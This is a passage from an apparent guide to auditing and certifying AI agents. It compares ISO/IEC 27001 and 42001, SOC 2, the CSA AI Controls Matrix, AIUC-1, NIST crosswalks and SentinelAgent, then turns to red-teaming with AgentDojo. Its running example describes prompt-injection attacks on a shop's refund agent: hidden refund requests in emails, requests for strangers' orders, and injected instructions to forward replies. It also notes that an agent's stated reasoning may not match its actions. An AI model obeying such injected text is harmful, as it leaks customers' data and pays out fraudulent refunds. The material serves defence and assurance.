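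For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system against the requirements and signs a declaration, so a binding duty does not always require independent assessment. The main exception is biometric systems, some of which an outside body must assess. A hiring agent could therefore be subject to Article 15 without anyone outside the company having tested it, while a refund agent with no such duty might have an auditor's certificate.

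The example agent is probably not high-risk, because answering complaints about parcels is not among the listed uses. But if the shop serves customers in the EU, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires it to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk, whatever software handles the data. The agent's login, which gives access to every customer's orders, is therefore a legal problem as well as the highest-scoring threat in the shop's threat model. The missing check on who owns an order is hard to defend under Article 32, whether or not a leak involves prompt injection.

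## Certifiable standards and what an auditor checks

Few legal duties that apply to agents involve an outside assessor, so business customers who want independent evidence usually ask for a certificate or an auditor's report. ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are the best-known options. All three cover much more than agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance and AIUC have since written schemes specifically for AI.

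SOC 2 is for companies that provide services to other businesses. Suppose the shop also runs its agent for a few smaller retailers, and one of them asks for proof that an independent party has examined the agent.

### How an assessment runs

An assessment starts with the company drafting a scope statement, which names the services, systems and locations the auditor will examine. "Customer service platform" would be too vague for the shop, because a reader could not tell whether it includes the model, the notes or the refund tool. AIUC suggests defining an "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which the company has approved the agent to work. The shop's envelope would list five tools, three credentials and the 200-euro limit. If the shop later added a tool that changes delivery addresses, a retailer could see that the assessment had not covered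 it.

The company and the auditor then agree on the criteria the auditor will test against. For an ISO certificate, these are the standard's requirements and the controls the company has selected. For a SOC 2 report, they are the AICPA's criteria, and the company writes its own controls to meet them. An auditor can note a weakness that no criterion covers but usually cannot withhold a certificate because of it.

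Next, the auditor sends a list of evidence requests. For the 200-euro rule, these might include the refund policy, the server's code, the names of everyone who can change that code, the record of changes and the payment log. Auditors question staff, watch them work and inspect records. They also run controls themselves, for example by requesting a 250-euro refund in a test copy and checking that the server holds it. Under the attestation rules, a SOC 2 auditor cannot conclude that a control worked just because staff say so.

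AIUC advises against relying on an agent's written explanation of why it made a refund, because a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took. It recommends execution records instead: inputs and outputs, retrieved content, tool calls with their parameters and results, the permissions used, and any human approvals. For an auditor, the order record and the courier's status are much better evidence that a customer qualified for a refund than a log entry where the agent wrote "customer qualifies", which shows only that the model produced those words.

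Auditors usually read only a sample of the records. Suppose the shop paid 400 refunds above 200 euros in six months, and eight had no approver's name. An auditor who picks 25 at random has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the eight. With a sample of 60, the chance is still about 27%. A clean sample suggests that failures are uncommon, but it cannot show that there were none.

For a rule in code, an auditor often tests one case of each kind and then checks that nobody changed the code during the audit period. This is reasonable because unchanged code should treat the next refund the same way. This method doesn't work for the sentence about real and recent orders in the agent's instructions, because the model may follow it in one email and not in the next.

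When a test fails, the auditor records an exception and looks for the cause. ISO auditors call it a nonconformity and grade it. A major one, such as a risk assessment that nobody carried out, blocks the certificate until the company corrects it. For a minor one, such as a late access review, the auditor usually needs only a credible plan to correct it. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, the auditor lists exceptions beside the tests that found them. If they are serious enough, the auditor qualifies the opinion, which means stating that the company did not fully meet the criteria. A report with an unqualified opinion can still list exceptions, so the retailer should read the test results too.

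The retailer learns less from an ISO certificate than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The certificate is a short document giving the scope, the edition of the standard and an expiry date, and companies rarely share the audit report behind it. A SOC 2 Type 2 report describes the tests and their results in detail, but companies normally share it only under a confidentiality agreement.

ISO certifiers return at least once a year for a surveillance audit of part of the management system, and they reassess the whole system before the three-year certificate expires. SOC 2 has no surveillance audits. The company orders a new report, usually every year, and may cover the months in between with an unaudited letter from its own managers stating that nothing important has changed.

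An agent can change a lot in those months. AIUC says a company should reassess after changes such as new models, prompts or tools, a higher approval threshold, or a new group of customers. It prefers retesting only the affected controls if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. If the shop raised its limit from 200 to 500 euros, it would repeat the refund tests but not the checks on who can read the mailbox.

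### What ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 require

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an organisation's information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to decide how to protect its information. The standard's main clauses are mandatory and require the organisation to assess its risks, choose how to treat them, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The organisation also compares the controls it has selected with the 93 listed in an annex, and records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it needs and why it has left out the others.

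Several annex controls apply to an agent, including those on access restriction, privileged accounts, logging, suppliers and system changes, but none of them mentions agents or prompt injection. The company therefore has to identify prompt injection in its own risk assessment. If the shop lists hostile emails as a risk and accepts losses of up to 200 euros per refund, the auditor will check that the person responsible approved this decision and that somebody reviews it. The shop itself decides whether 200 euros is a sensible limit.

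ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same structure to the management of AI. It adds an assessment of how an AI system could affect individuals and society. For the shop, this should include the effect on honest customers whose claims the agent rejects. Of the 38 controls in the standard's annex, those most relevant to an agent require the organisation to define how it tests the system, monitor it in operation, and keep event logs at least while the system is in use.

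The standard does not specify which attacks to test or how many the system must resist. The shop could write a test plan with 200 ordinary complaints and no hostile emails, pass it, and show the auditor complete records. A good auditor would object if the shop's risk register listed hostile emails. Otherwise, the auditor would have to challenge the risk assessment itself, which requires some knowledge of how agents fail.

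SOC 2 requires the security criteria, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The security criteria cover the agent's access to data and refer to least privilege. Processing integrity is closer to the refund problem, because it concerns whether processing is valid, accurate and authorised, but the shop could leave it out. If the shop also "carves out" the company that hosts the model, the report would cover how the shop supervises that supplier, but not the supplier's own controls.

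The retailer should ask for a Type 2 report and check that the shop's description of its system in the report mentions the agent. A clean Type 2 report on the shop's order database could be accurate and still provide no evidence about refunds made by a model.

ISO/IEC 27090 fills in some of the technical detail that the management standards omit. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page from a security consultancy, reports that work on the standard began in 2022 and that ISO published it in October 2026. The standard covers at least a dozen attacks on AI systems, including poisoned data, model theft and prompt injection. It spends about a page on each, explaining how the attack works, its possible effects, and how to detect and reduce it. IsecT notes that the standard largely disregards accidents and insiders, so a model misreading a courier's message would be outside its main focus.

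A company cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 27090 because it contains guidance rather than requirements. It can still affect an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, because ISO/IEC 27001 allows a company to take controls from any source. If a company added ISO/IEC 27090's measures against prompt injection to its statement of applicability, its auditor would check whether the company had implemented them.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

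The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much more detailed than the ISO annexes. In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026), an analyst at the Alliance, counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains in the current version, up from 243 in the first version of 2025. The matrix includes all of the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services, so many of its controls cover ordinary matters such as data centres, encryption keys and business continuity. Its Model Security domain has 13 controls for AI models, on subjects such as poisoning and the protection of model weights.

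Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) says the accompanying assessment and audit materials matter more than the four extra controls. It lists Model Security as new in version 1.1, but Bregkou says the domain dates from the first version. A company that has assessed itself against the 2025 matrix therefore doesn't have a new domain to work through.

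The matrix divides responsibility among five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The shop built its agent on somebody else's model, so it would be an application provider, and the retailers that use the agent would be AI customers. The shop would identify its AI systems, select the controls that fit its role, implement them and assess itself with a 320-question questionnaire. It could publish the answers in the STAR registry at Level 1 or have an outside auditor assess it for Level 2.

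The Alliance also publishes a separate set of auditing guidelines for each role. Control A&A-05 requires a process for managing audits. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, an auditor checks whether the company's audit charter explicitly includes AI functions, whether the company audits its AI components during release cycles or separately, and whether those audits cover input and output validation. The shop could pass all three checks with good paperwork. Passing would show that it examines its agent regularly, but not how the agent responds to a hostile email.

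The Alliance is also preparing an annex on catastrophic risks, such as the loss of human oversight. According to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026), pilot assessments and assessor training are due in the first half of 2027, and public registry entries in the second half. The announcement did not include the text of any controls. Assessors therefore cannot yet confirm a supplier's claim to meet the annex.

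### AIUC-1 and its revisions

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes written specifically for agents. The 15 July 2026 release has 51 active requirements and two retired ones. Some of the 51 are optional, and the others apply depending on what the agent can do and where it runs. AIUC gives no total for controls, so any published total depends on how the publisher groups them. Counting each measure under the active requirements gives about 180, of which roughly two-thirds are labelled "should" and the rest "may".

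AIUC-1 is more specific about an agent's actions than the ISO standards or SOC 2. Requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, includes transaction caps and limits on how often an agent can use its tools. The shop's 200-euro limit and a daily cap on refunds would both count as evidence. The standard does not set the figures, so the shop could choose a daily cap that is too high to protect it.

In one set of AIUC-1's quarterly third-party tests, testers attempt unauthorised actions and try to reach restricted data through the agent's tools. Another set covers prompt injection and other adversarial inputs. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might see similar tests if the company had chosen to run them, but that standard doesn't set a quarterly schedule for them.

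Many of the safeguards that matter most for agents are optional ("may") controls. They include a unique identity for each agent, human approval for sensitive tool calls, records of the full chain of an agent's actions, tamper-evident logs, sandboxes, and checks for unauthorised changes to MCP tool descriptions. Two certified agents can therefore have quite different protection. The certificate's name does not show which optional controls the auditor examined, so the retailer should ask.

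AIUC-1 leaves most general security to other schemes. Bregkou compared it with the AI Controls Matrix and found that 104 of the matrix's 247 controls had no counterpart in AIUC-1. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of these to ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and a related privacy standard, including controls on physical security, staff and business continuity. An AIUC-1 certificate alone would not show whether a former employee can still log in to the shop's office computers.

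Based on the matrix, Bregkou counts the other seven, including a control against prompt injection, as real additions. This claim needs care because AIUC-1 also requires tests for prompt injection and monitoring to detect it. The difference seems to be whether testing and monitoring count as a control that prevents the attack. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), which maps the standard to the Top 10 for agents, identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements.

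AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The first update of 2026 merged two requirements into others and, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, introduced controls for voice agents. The April revision added requirements for MCP and for communication between agents. Under the July text, a company should authenticate whoever connects to its MCP server, have agents authenticate each other, and encrypt the data passing between them. Signing messages between agents is optional.

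Suppose the shop passed its annual audit in February 2026. Its auditor would have used a version of the criteria without the April requirements, and might not have asked whether the MCP server accepts requests from programs other than the shop's own scaffolding. The shop's certificate could still be valid in August, even though a competitor certified in July had answered that question. AIUC recommends recording the version of the criteria in every assessment, and a retailer comparing the two companies would need to know that version as well as the certification date.

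ISO/IEC 27001 changes much more slowly. Its current edition is from 2022, and organizations certified to the previous edition had until the end of October 2025 to switch. That gave auditors and customers time to learn the new text, but three years is a long time for a technology that barely had tool protocols at the start. Frequent revision also makes comparisons between standards go out of date. Bregkou published her comparison, which used AIUC-1's second-quarter text, on 14 July, a day before AIUC released the next version.

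### One requirement from each scheme

The table lists one requirement from each scheme and the evidence an auditor might accept from the shop. The ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 requirements concern access to data, so they apply to the agent's login to the order database, which is the weakness with the highest score in the shop's threat model. The other two concern testing and the management of audits.

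| Scheme | Requirement | Acceptable evidence | What the shop decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Control 8.3: restrict access to information in line with the access policy | The policy, the agent's database permissions, records of access reviews | What the policy allows |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Control A.6.2.4: define and document how to verify and validate the AI system | A test plan with pass criteria, the results, approval for release | Which tests to run and what counts as a pass |
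| SOC 2 | Criterion CC6.3: grant, change and remove access by role, with least privilege in mind | A sample of access requests, approvals and removals from the period | Which controls meet the criterion |
| AI Controls Matrix | A&A-05: manage audits from planning to remediation | An audit charter that includes the agent, audit plans, past reports and their follow-up | How often to audit the agent |
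| AIUC-1 | A003: limit the agent's data access by task, user role, agent role and context | Configuration that returns only the sender's orders to the model | How to set and enforce the limits |

Under ISO/IEC 27001, the shop might pass with a login that can read every order, if its policy gives customer service accounts that access and somebody reviews it on time. A SOC 2 auditor who took least privilege seriously might object, but the shop could answer that the agent needs access to every record because any customer may write in. This answer is weaker under AIUC-1's wording, because the context of a request includes who sent the email. The shop's proposed fix, having the server reject requests for other people's orders, would be good evidence under all three.

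The ISO/IEC 42001 requirement would help only if the test plan included asking the agent for a stranger's order. One such test, with a message like "I'm using my work address today", would probably reveal more about the leak than a year of access reviews. Under A&A-05, the shop would need to show that it includes the agent in its audits and follows up on the findings, but the control does not require that test either.

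### Who pays for the assessment

In all these schemes, the company under assessment normally pays the assessor. The retailer who relies on the result usually pays nothing and has little say in the scope. Auditors therefore have a reason to be lenient to avoid losing clients, although accreditation and professional rules limit how lenient they can be. Accredited certifiers may not advise clients on the management systems they certify, and accountants who issue SOC 2 reports must be independent of the companies they examine. ISO also earns money from selling its standards.

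The Cloud Security Alliance publishes the matrix, runs the registry and promotes both, so its claims about their value are also advertising. It credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work, with supporting the launch of the catastrophic risk annex. This support makes the annex less dependent on what companies would pay for, but also gives one funder some influence over which risks receive attention.

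AIUC is a private company that raised $15 million from investors in July 2025, according to Mindgard, a security vendor. It needs more companies to seek certification. AIUC also has a larger role in each assessment than ISO or the AICPA does. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's team helps a client fix its gaps, including those in its policies and technical safeguards, and then runs the technical tests.

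This arrangement has a practical benefit, since people who have seen many agents fail are well placed to help a client repair one. But it also means that AIUC tests safeguards its own team helped design, which an accredited ISO certifier could not do with a management system. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". Many certified agents could then share the same mistake. A retailer with a lot at stake could ask for the outside auditor's findings separately from AIUC's test results, or pay a tester with no role in the certificate to attack the agent.

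## Crosswalks from risks to controls

A company that has passed an audit still has to work out which of OWASP's risks the audited controls address. Crosswalks can save it much of that work. But they only compare documents, so they are evidence of what two texts have in common, not of how any particular agent behaves.

### What a link can mean

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), describe how NIST wants people to record such links. They point out that many existing mappings record only that two entries are related. If a table links another standard's "identity governance" control to AC-2, SP 800-53's control on account management, the reader can't tell whether the two are equivalent, whether one helps achieve the other, or whether they merely overlap. NIST calls this kind of table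 a "concept crosswalk". It takes the least effort to make and is good for pointing readers to more information, but anyone who wants to rely on a link still has to read both documents.

NIST's set theory style is more informative. The mapper compares the content of two entries and chooses one of five relations. The examples below are invented rules for the shop.

| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example of A | Example of B |
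|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, possibly in different words | An employee approves refunds above 200 euros | Refunds over 200 euros need staff approval |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A and more | Log every refund | Log every action the agent takes |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B and more | Log every action the agent takes | Log every refund |
| Intersects with | They overlap, but each has content the other lacks | Log every refund and keep the log for a year | Log every action the agent takes |
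| No relationship | No overlap | Lock the server room | Remove hidden text from emails |

The direction of a mapping matters to a company that wants credit for work it has already done. If a shop logs every action, it has also logged every refund, but logging every refund doesn't mean it has logged every action. If two rules only partly overlap, following one doesn't fully satisfy the other.

The mapper also states whether the two entries were compared by their wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. Scarfone and colleagues give an example in which two NIST frameworks have almost the same sentence about managing credentials, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning if the two words mean the same thing in their respective documents. Two mappers could therefore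 correctly record different relations for the same pair.

In a supportive mapping, entry A supports entry B if applying A, alone or with other measures, achieves B "in whole or in part". The mapper can add that A is an example of how to achieve B, is integral to B (B is impossible without it), or precedes B (it has to be in place first). For instance, giving the agent its own login precedes logging its refunds separately from those of employees. The mapper can also mark entries as identical, equivalent, contrary or unrelated.

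None of these relations means "satisfies". An assessor can conclude that the shop satisfies a requirement only after examining the shop's system, and a mapper has seen only two documents. "Supports" comes closest, but it doesn't specify how much of the requirement remains to be met. "Related to" is weaker because it doesn't give a direction, and it can also describe two rules that contradict each other.

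Linking a risk to a control is harder than linking two controls because a control does not contain a risk, so prompt injection cannot be described as a subset of least privilege. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no way to map a technology's components to catalogued threats and countermeasures, and they ask anyone who needs a custom mapping style to contact NIST. One workaround is to restate the risk as a goal, such as "the agent reveals an order only to the customer who placed it", and then identify the controls that support it.

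They also recommend that mappers write down who will use the mapping and why, give a reason for each link, and have other experts review a sample. They advise against recording every indirect or weak link, since a table full of them would lose its value. A missing link may therefore mean only that the mapper considered it too weak or indirect to include. Anyone who counts missing links as gaps needs to know how complete the mapper intended the table to be.

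### The published crosswalks

The broadest crosswalk for AI agents is the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026). It maps 51 risks from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO documents, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act. That makes 1,275 pairs of risks and frameworks. At 20 minutes per pair, the mapping would take one expert 425 hours, or more than ten working weeks, excluding review.

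OWASP treats a mapping as unreviewed until a named reviewer signs it, so the shop should check for that name before citing the mapping to an auditor. A signature makes someone answerable for the mapping, but a single reviewer can easily make the same mistake as the person who created it.

One use OWASP suggests for the crosswalk is assessing gaps in coverage. To do this, the shop would need to know more than which controls are linked to a risk. If it marked a risk as covered whenever it had implemented one linked control, a log that records a bad refund would count as much as a rule that blocks it.

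Appendix A of the 2026 Top 10 for LLM applications has its own mappings, which OWASP expanded to cover NIST, MITRE ATLAS, the Top 10 for agents and CWE, a catalogue of common types of software and hardware weakness. The links between the two Top 10 lists are useful to the shop, which has to read both. ATLAS lists attacks and CWE lists weaknesses, so the number of links next to a risk doesn't indicate how many controls address it.

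In May 2026, OWASP published a two-way crosswalk between AIUC-1 and the Top 10 for agents. A company can look up the risks related to an AIUC-1 requirement, or the requirements related to a risk. Scarfone and colleagues consider it good practice to work in both directions even for a one-way table, because this sometimes reveals links the mapper had missed.

The eight gaps that OWASP found in AIUC-1 are mainly in five areas:

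- agent identity
- runtime containment, which limits what a running agent can do if it goes wrong
- monitoring of the system's architecture
- supply chain attestation, or verifiable evidence of where components came from
- schema controls, which restrict the format of data that agents and tools exchange

AIUC-1 may still address a subject that the crosswalk lists as a gap. Its July text, for example, includes agent identity as an optional control. AIUC released that text after OWASP published the crosswalk, so a buyer would have to check which of the eight gaps remain. The analysis compares AIUC-1 with OWASP's list, so it is unlikely to reveal a risk that both documents omit.

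The Cloud Security Alliance accepted public comments until June 2025 on a draft of its *AICM mapping to NIST 600-1*, which linked the AI Controls Matrix to NIST's profile for generative AI. It asked reviewers whether the links were accurate, complete and applicable. An open review can bring in expertise the publisher lacks, but reviewers choose which rows to read, so some rows may get no attention.

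The Secure Controls Framework, a general catalogue of security controls, gives a rationale, a relation type and a strength for its links to OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for ordinary web applications. That is not one of the AI lists, but the links show that a publisher can provide this much detail.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) links incidents to OWASP's agentic risks using a written rule for the evidence that each risk requires. To assign ASI04, the supply chain entry, a coder needs evidence that a component such as a plugin, an MCP server or an update was hostile, compromised or tampered with. The registry also stores the reason for every link so that another person can check it.

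The registry's 451 incidents within the scope of OWASP's list have 964 links to risks, an average of 2.14 each. Of these incidents, 350 have more than one link, so a company that assigned one control to each risk could easily misjudge what a control does. The registry labels another 36 incidents "out of scope" instead of leaving the field blank. Crosswalks would benefit from a similar label, because a blank cell can mean either that the mapper found no link or that nobody looked.

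### Connecting documents through a hub

Publishers could also avoid some of the work by mapping each document to a shared set of requirements instead of directly to every other document. OpenCRE, an open-source project that began at OWASP, uses this approach. Connecting four risk lists to 25 frameworks would then take 29 mappings, one per document, instead of 100, one per pair. A publisher that revised its document would have to update only one mapping.

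The drawback is that links inferred through the hub can be wrong. Suppose the hub has a requirement to log and limit refunds. One standard requires companies to log refunds and logins, and another requires them to limit refunds and discounts. Both intersect with the hub's requirement, but they have nothing in common with each other. Subset relations are safer, because if requirement A is a subset of the hub's requirement, which is a subset of requirement B, then A is a subset of B. A hub that records only that requirements are "related" doesn't show which of these cases applies.

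The MOSAIC group formed in April 2026 to coordinate the publishers. It could be especially useful if it got them to state relation types and document versions in the same way. But the publishers have a stake in the results, because a framework looks more valuable when it appears to cover many of the risks on other lists.

### The 193-threat comparison

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) scores how well 16 frameworks cover 193 threats, which goes further than linking entries. The paper responds to NIST's request for information on agent security. A score of 1 means minimal guidance on a threat, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means a direct and specific mitigation.

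The threats came largely from a generative AI model. The group first wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters. It then prompted the model to find threats in each part and explain how they differed from known risks of single, stateless AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI first reviewed them, and the group removed or revised threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final taxonomy has 193 main items in nine categories.

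| Framework | What it is | Threats covered at least moderately | Threats covered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic guidance | The Top 10 for agents | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit | US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | Threat model and defences for agents, by two authors at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attack techniques | 52.8% | 9.8% |

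The direct shares for the CDAO toolkit and ATFAA-SHIELD come from subtracting their moderate shares from their totals. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covered 48.7% at least moderately.

OWASP's guidance covered 28 threats directly and 98 moderately, and gave minimal guidance on the other 67. Its 65.3% coverage is therefore mostly indirect help. A direct score also doesn't show that a mitigation works, because Nguyen and colleagues scored only what the documents contain and did not test the mitigations.

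The paper gives little information about how the group scored the frameworks. Its method and analysis sections attribute the scoring only to "we", and neither reports that two people scored the same items independently or measures how far they agreed. Scorers could disagree because the line between indirect coverage and minimal guidance is a matter of judgement. OWASP leads the CDAO toolkit and ATFAA-SHIELD by only six threats out of 193, so a second scorer who was slightly stricter with OWASP could have changed the order. Its 32-threat lead over NIST's framework would be harder to reverse.

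*Beyond the Mandate*, the study of agent payments that compared STRIDE with a catalogue of 48 threats, does report an agreement check. Two annotators reviewed the 16 threats for which the LLM judge had found no counterpart in the STRIDE results, and they agreed on 15 (about 94%). But one annotator labelled all 16 "distinct" and the other labelled 15 that way, so someone who wrote "distinct" every time without reading the threats would have matched the second annotator just as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero for these labels. An agreement check on the 193 threats would also need such a correction, since most frameworks probably scored 1 on many items.

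The paper's results also contradict the claim in its abstract that no framework covers a majority of any single category. If OWASP's guidance covers 65.3% of all the threats, it must cover more than half of at least one category. The claim may be a garbled version of a different finding about average scores across all 16 frameworks.

### Which threats had the least coverage

Non-determinism, where the same input can lead to different actions, had the lowest average score across the 16 frameworks, at 1.231. For instance, the example agent might grant a refund for one complaint and refuse it for an identical complaint the next day. Data leakage had the next lowest average, at 1.340, followed by the exploitation of trust between agents or between agents and people, at 1.369. Memory poisoning had the highest average, at 1.578, but even that score is fairly close to minimal guidance.

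For five of the threats, no framework scored above 1. Three of these involve specific planning methods, including Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program explores many possible sequences of actions before choosing one, and hierarchical task planning, which breaks a job into smaller tasks according to stored methods. The example agent uses neither of these two. The fourth threat concerns the exploitation of efficiency measures and resource limits. The fifth, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a residual category, so a framework could hardly give direct and specific guidance on it.

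The way Nguyen and colleagues divided the threats also affects the totals. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation have 34 items each, together more than half of the 193, while injection has only seven, or 3.6%. A framework with excellent advice on injection and none on tree search would therefore get a low total, even though injection is a much larger problem for the shop. Dividing a category into many narrow threats also makes it harder for a general rule to count as direct coverage. The data leakage items include leaks through graphics-card memory and network traffic patterns, so the category's low score doesn't mean the frameworks neglect ordinary leaks, such as sending a customer someone else's order.

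The comparison also uses one scale for documents with different purposes. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves out specific technical safeguards, so it could hardly get many scores of 3.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI audits, supports the broader finding that established frameworks contain little about agents. It links agentic risks most strongly to OWASP's Top 10 for agents, AIUC-1 and a Cloud Security Alliance profile, all from 2025 or 2026, and its links to other frameworks are thin. This makes it more likely that the shortage is real, but both studies compare documents, and a general control can protect an agent without mentioning agents.

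### SentinelAgent's mapping to SP 800-53

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, maps 20 controls from SP 800-53 to systems in which agents pass work to each other. SentinelAgent is a design for such systems. Ordinary software, not an LLM, issues a signed token whenever one agent delegates a task to another. Each token lists the actions the receiving agent may take, and no agent can pass on more authority than it has. Patil's table links each control to a part of this design. Five of the rows are:

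| Control | Patil's interpretation for agents | Linked part of SentinelAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow | Personal data must not reach an agent with low trust | Authority narrows with each delegation |
| AC-6, least privilege | Each subtask gets the minimum permissions | Authority narrows with each delegation |
| AU-3, content of audit records | The log shows the full chain, with intent and policy | Each token contains a cryptographic link to the previous one |
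| IA-9, service identification | Agents authenticate to each other | The service that issues tokens |
| SI-4, system monitoring | The system watches for drift from the user's intent | A language model compares the subtask with the original request |

The mapping is useful because it gives concrete meanings to controls written for any kind of system, and NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. However, it does not label the type of relation each link represents, and Patil, the only author, does not report that anyone else reviewed the links.

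The AC-6 row shows why relation types would help. SentinelAgent requires each agent's permissions to be a subset of those of the agent that delegated to it. Because a set is a subset of itself, an agent can pass on all its permissions. If the shop's agent gave its full database login to a second agent that handled refunds, the delegation would satisfy the rule, but the second agent would have far more access than it needed. The rule therefore supports least privilege in part, and the shop would still have to choose the right permissions at the start.

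The links also differ in reliability, though the table presents them the same way. Fixed rules enforce the limits on authority, but the SI-4 row depends on language analysis, which on its own caught only 13% of the malicious requests that the attacker had carefully rephrased in Patil's tests.

Patil selected controls that apply to at least one step in delegation, such as issuing a token or calling a tool. Under this rule, Patil left out SC-5, which covers denial of service, as a matter of network infrastructure. But denial of service is one of the threats to the example agent. The table omits SC-5 because of its chosen scope, which doesn't mean the shop can ignore the control.

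A second table, which links SentinelAgent to OWASP's Top 10 for agents, is less reliable. Patil claims full coverage of nine of the ten risks, but the table marks only eight as full. Six entries also have different names from OWASP's. For example, the table lists ASI04 as "Uncontrolled Autonomy" and ASI10 as "Insufficient Logging", while OWASP uses those codes for supply chain vulnerabilities and rogue agents. The table's "full" rating for ASI10 is therefore not evidence that SentinelAgent covers rogue agents.

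SentinelAgent also blocked all 150 attacks in a benchmark of 516 scenarios. Patil created both the benchmark and the defence, and acknowledges designing the attack categories so that the system's checks could catch them. Such a test evaluates the software and doesn't show whether the 20 controls were the right ones to map.

### Mapping the shop's database login

The same method works for the weakness with the highest score in the shop's threat model. The agent's login can read every customer's orders, which falls under ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. The shop should first define the purpose of the mapping, as Scarfone and colleagues advise. Here, the purpose is to show the shop's developers how far AC-6 and IA-9 help ensure that the agent reveals an order only to the customer who placed it.

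That can go wrong in at least two ways. Someone can email the genuine agent and ask about a stranger's order, or an unauthorised program can connect to the MCP server and read orders without going through the agent.

| Path | AC-6, least privilege | IA-9, service identification | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gets the agent to look up a stranger's order | Supports the goal in part, as an example of how to achieve it | No relationship | A forged sender address; wrong recipients for the reply |
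| An unauthorised program connects to the MCP server | Supports the goal in part, by limiting what the program can read | Supports the goal in part, by rejecting programs that cannot prove their identity | A program that has stolen the agent's own credentials |

AC-6 is an example of how to achieve the goal because the shop could instead move order enquiries to a web page where customers log in, or have code check each reply before sending it. How much AC-6 helps depends on how the shop defines the agent's task. A login that reads every order is arguably necessary to "answer customers' questions about orders", but not to "answer this sender's question about this sender's orders", so AC-6 would stop the leak only if the shop used the second, narrower definition.

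IA-9 does not help against the emailed request, because the agent that asks for the stranger's order is the genuine one. A general crosswalk could still reasonably link IA-9 to ASI03, which also includes leaked credentials. But a reader who relied on that link to protect this agent would install certificates and leave it exposed to the most obvious attack.

If the shop later added a second agent, it might also need to implement IA-9 before AC-6, because the server would have to identify the calling agent before it could give the refund agent and the enquiry agent different permissions. With only one agent, the shop can limit the lookup tool straight away.

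The forged address needs another control, IA-8 in SP 800-53, which covers identifying users from outside the organisation. For the shop, that would mean a customer login. Patil interprets IA-8 as a control on contractors' agents, which makes sense for a government system but would not lead the shop to apply it to customers.

An agent can look up the correct information and still leak it by sending the result to the wrong person. For instance, it might follow an injected instruction to copy the reply to another address. The server could prevent this by fixing the recipient to the address on the customer's account. Patil describes a similar limitation in SentinelAgent, where a list of permitted operations cannot stop an agent from misusing one of them.

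To go from "supports" to "satisfies", the shop would need evidence from its own system: an access policy that states the narrower task, a server configuration that enforces it, and the results of test emails that ask for other customers' orders. Fixing the server would not change the link between ASI03 and AC-6 in any crosswalk, even though the agent would leak orders before the fix and refuse to share them afterwards.

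## Red-team experiments on agents

Red-teaming means making authorised attacks on a system to find out how it fails. To learn whether the shop's agent would refund someone who hid instructions in an email, for example, a tester has to send it such an email. Researchers usually attack a copy of the system that holds invented data, so nobody loses money and they can repeat a test with one thing changed.

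### How a test is set up

Many experiments use a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank, each with its own data and tools. Every test combines two tasks. The user task is the agent's legitimate job, such as paying a bill, and the injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attack text goes where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, and pairing each one with the attacker goals for its setting gives 629 tests.

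When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the simulated data to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

The shop could build a test in the same way. It would fill a copy of its database with invented orders and give the agent a complaint to answer, with a hidden request in the text for a 190-euro refund on a parcel that had arrived. A short script would then check the test payment log for that refund.

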